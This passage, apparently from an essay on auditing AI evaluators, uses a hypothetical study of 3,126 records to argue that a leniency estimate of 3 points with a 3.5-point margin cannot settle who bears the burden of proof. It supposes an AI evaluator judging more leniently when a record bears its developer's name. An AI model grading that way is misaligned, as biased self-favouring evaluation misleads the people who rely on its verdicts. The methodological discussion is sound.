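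A study also cannot decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the experiment with 3,126 labelled records finds that an evaluator is 3 points more lenient when a record carries Anthropic's name, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The true figure could plausibly be anything from half a point of extra severity to 6.5 points of leniency. Someone who thinks critics must prove bias would say they have failed to, while someone who thinks the evaluator must prove its independence would answer that it has not ruled out a bias of 6 points. Both would be reading the result correctly, and a larger study would help only if its result clearly favoured one side.
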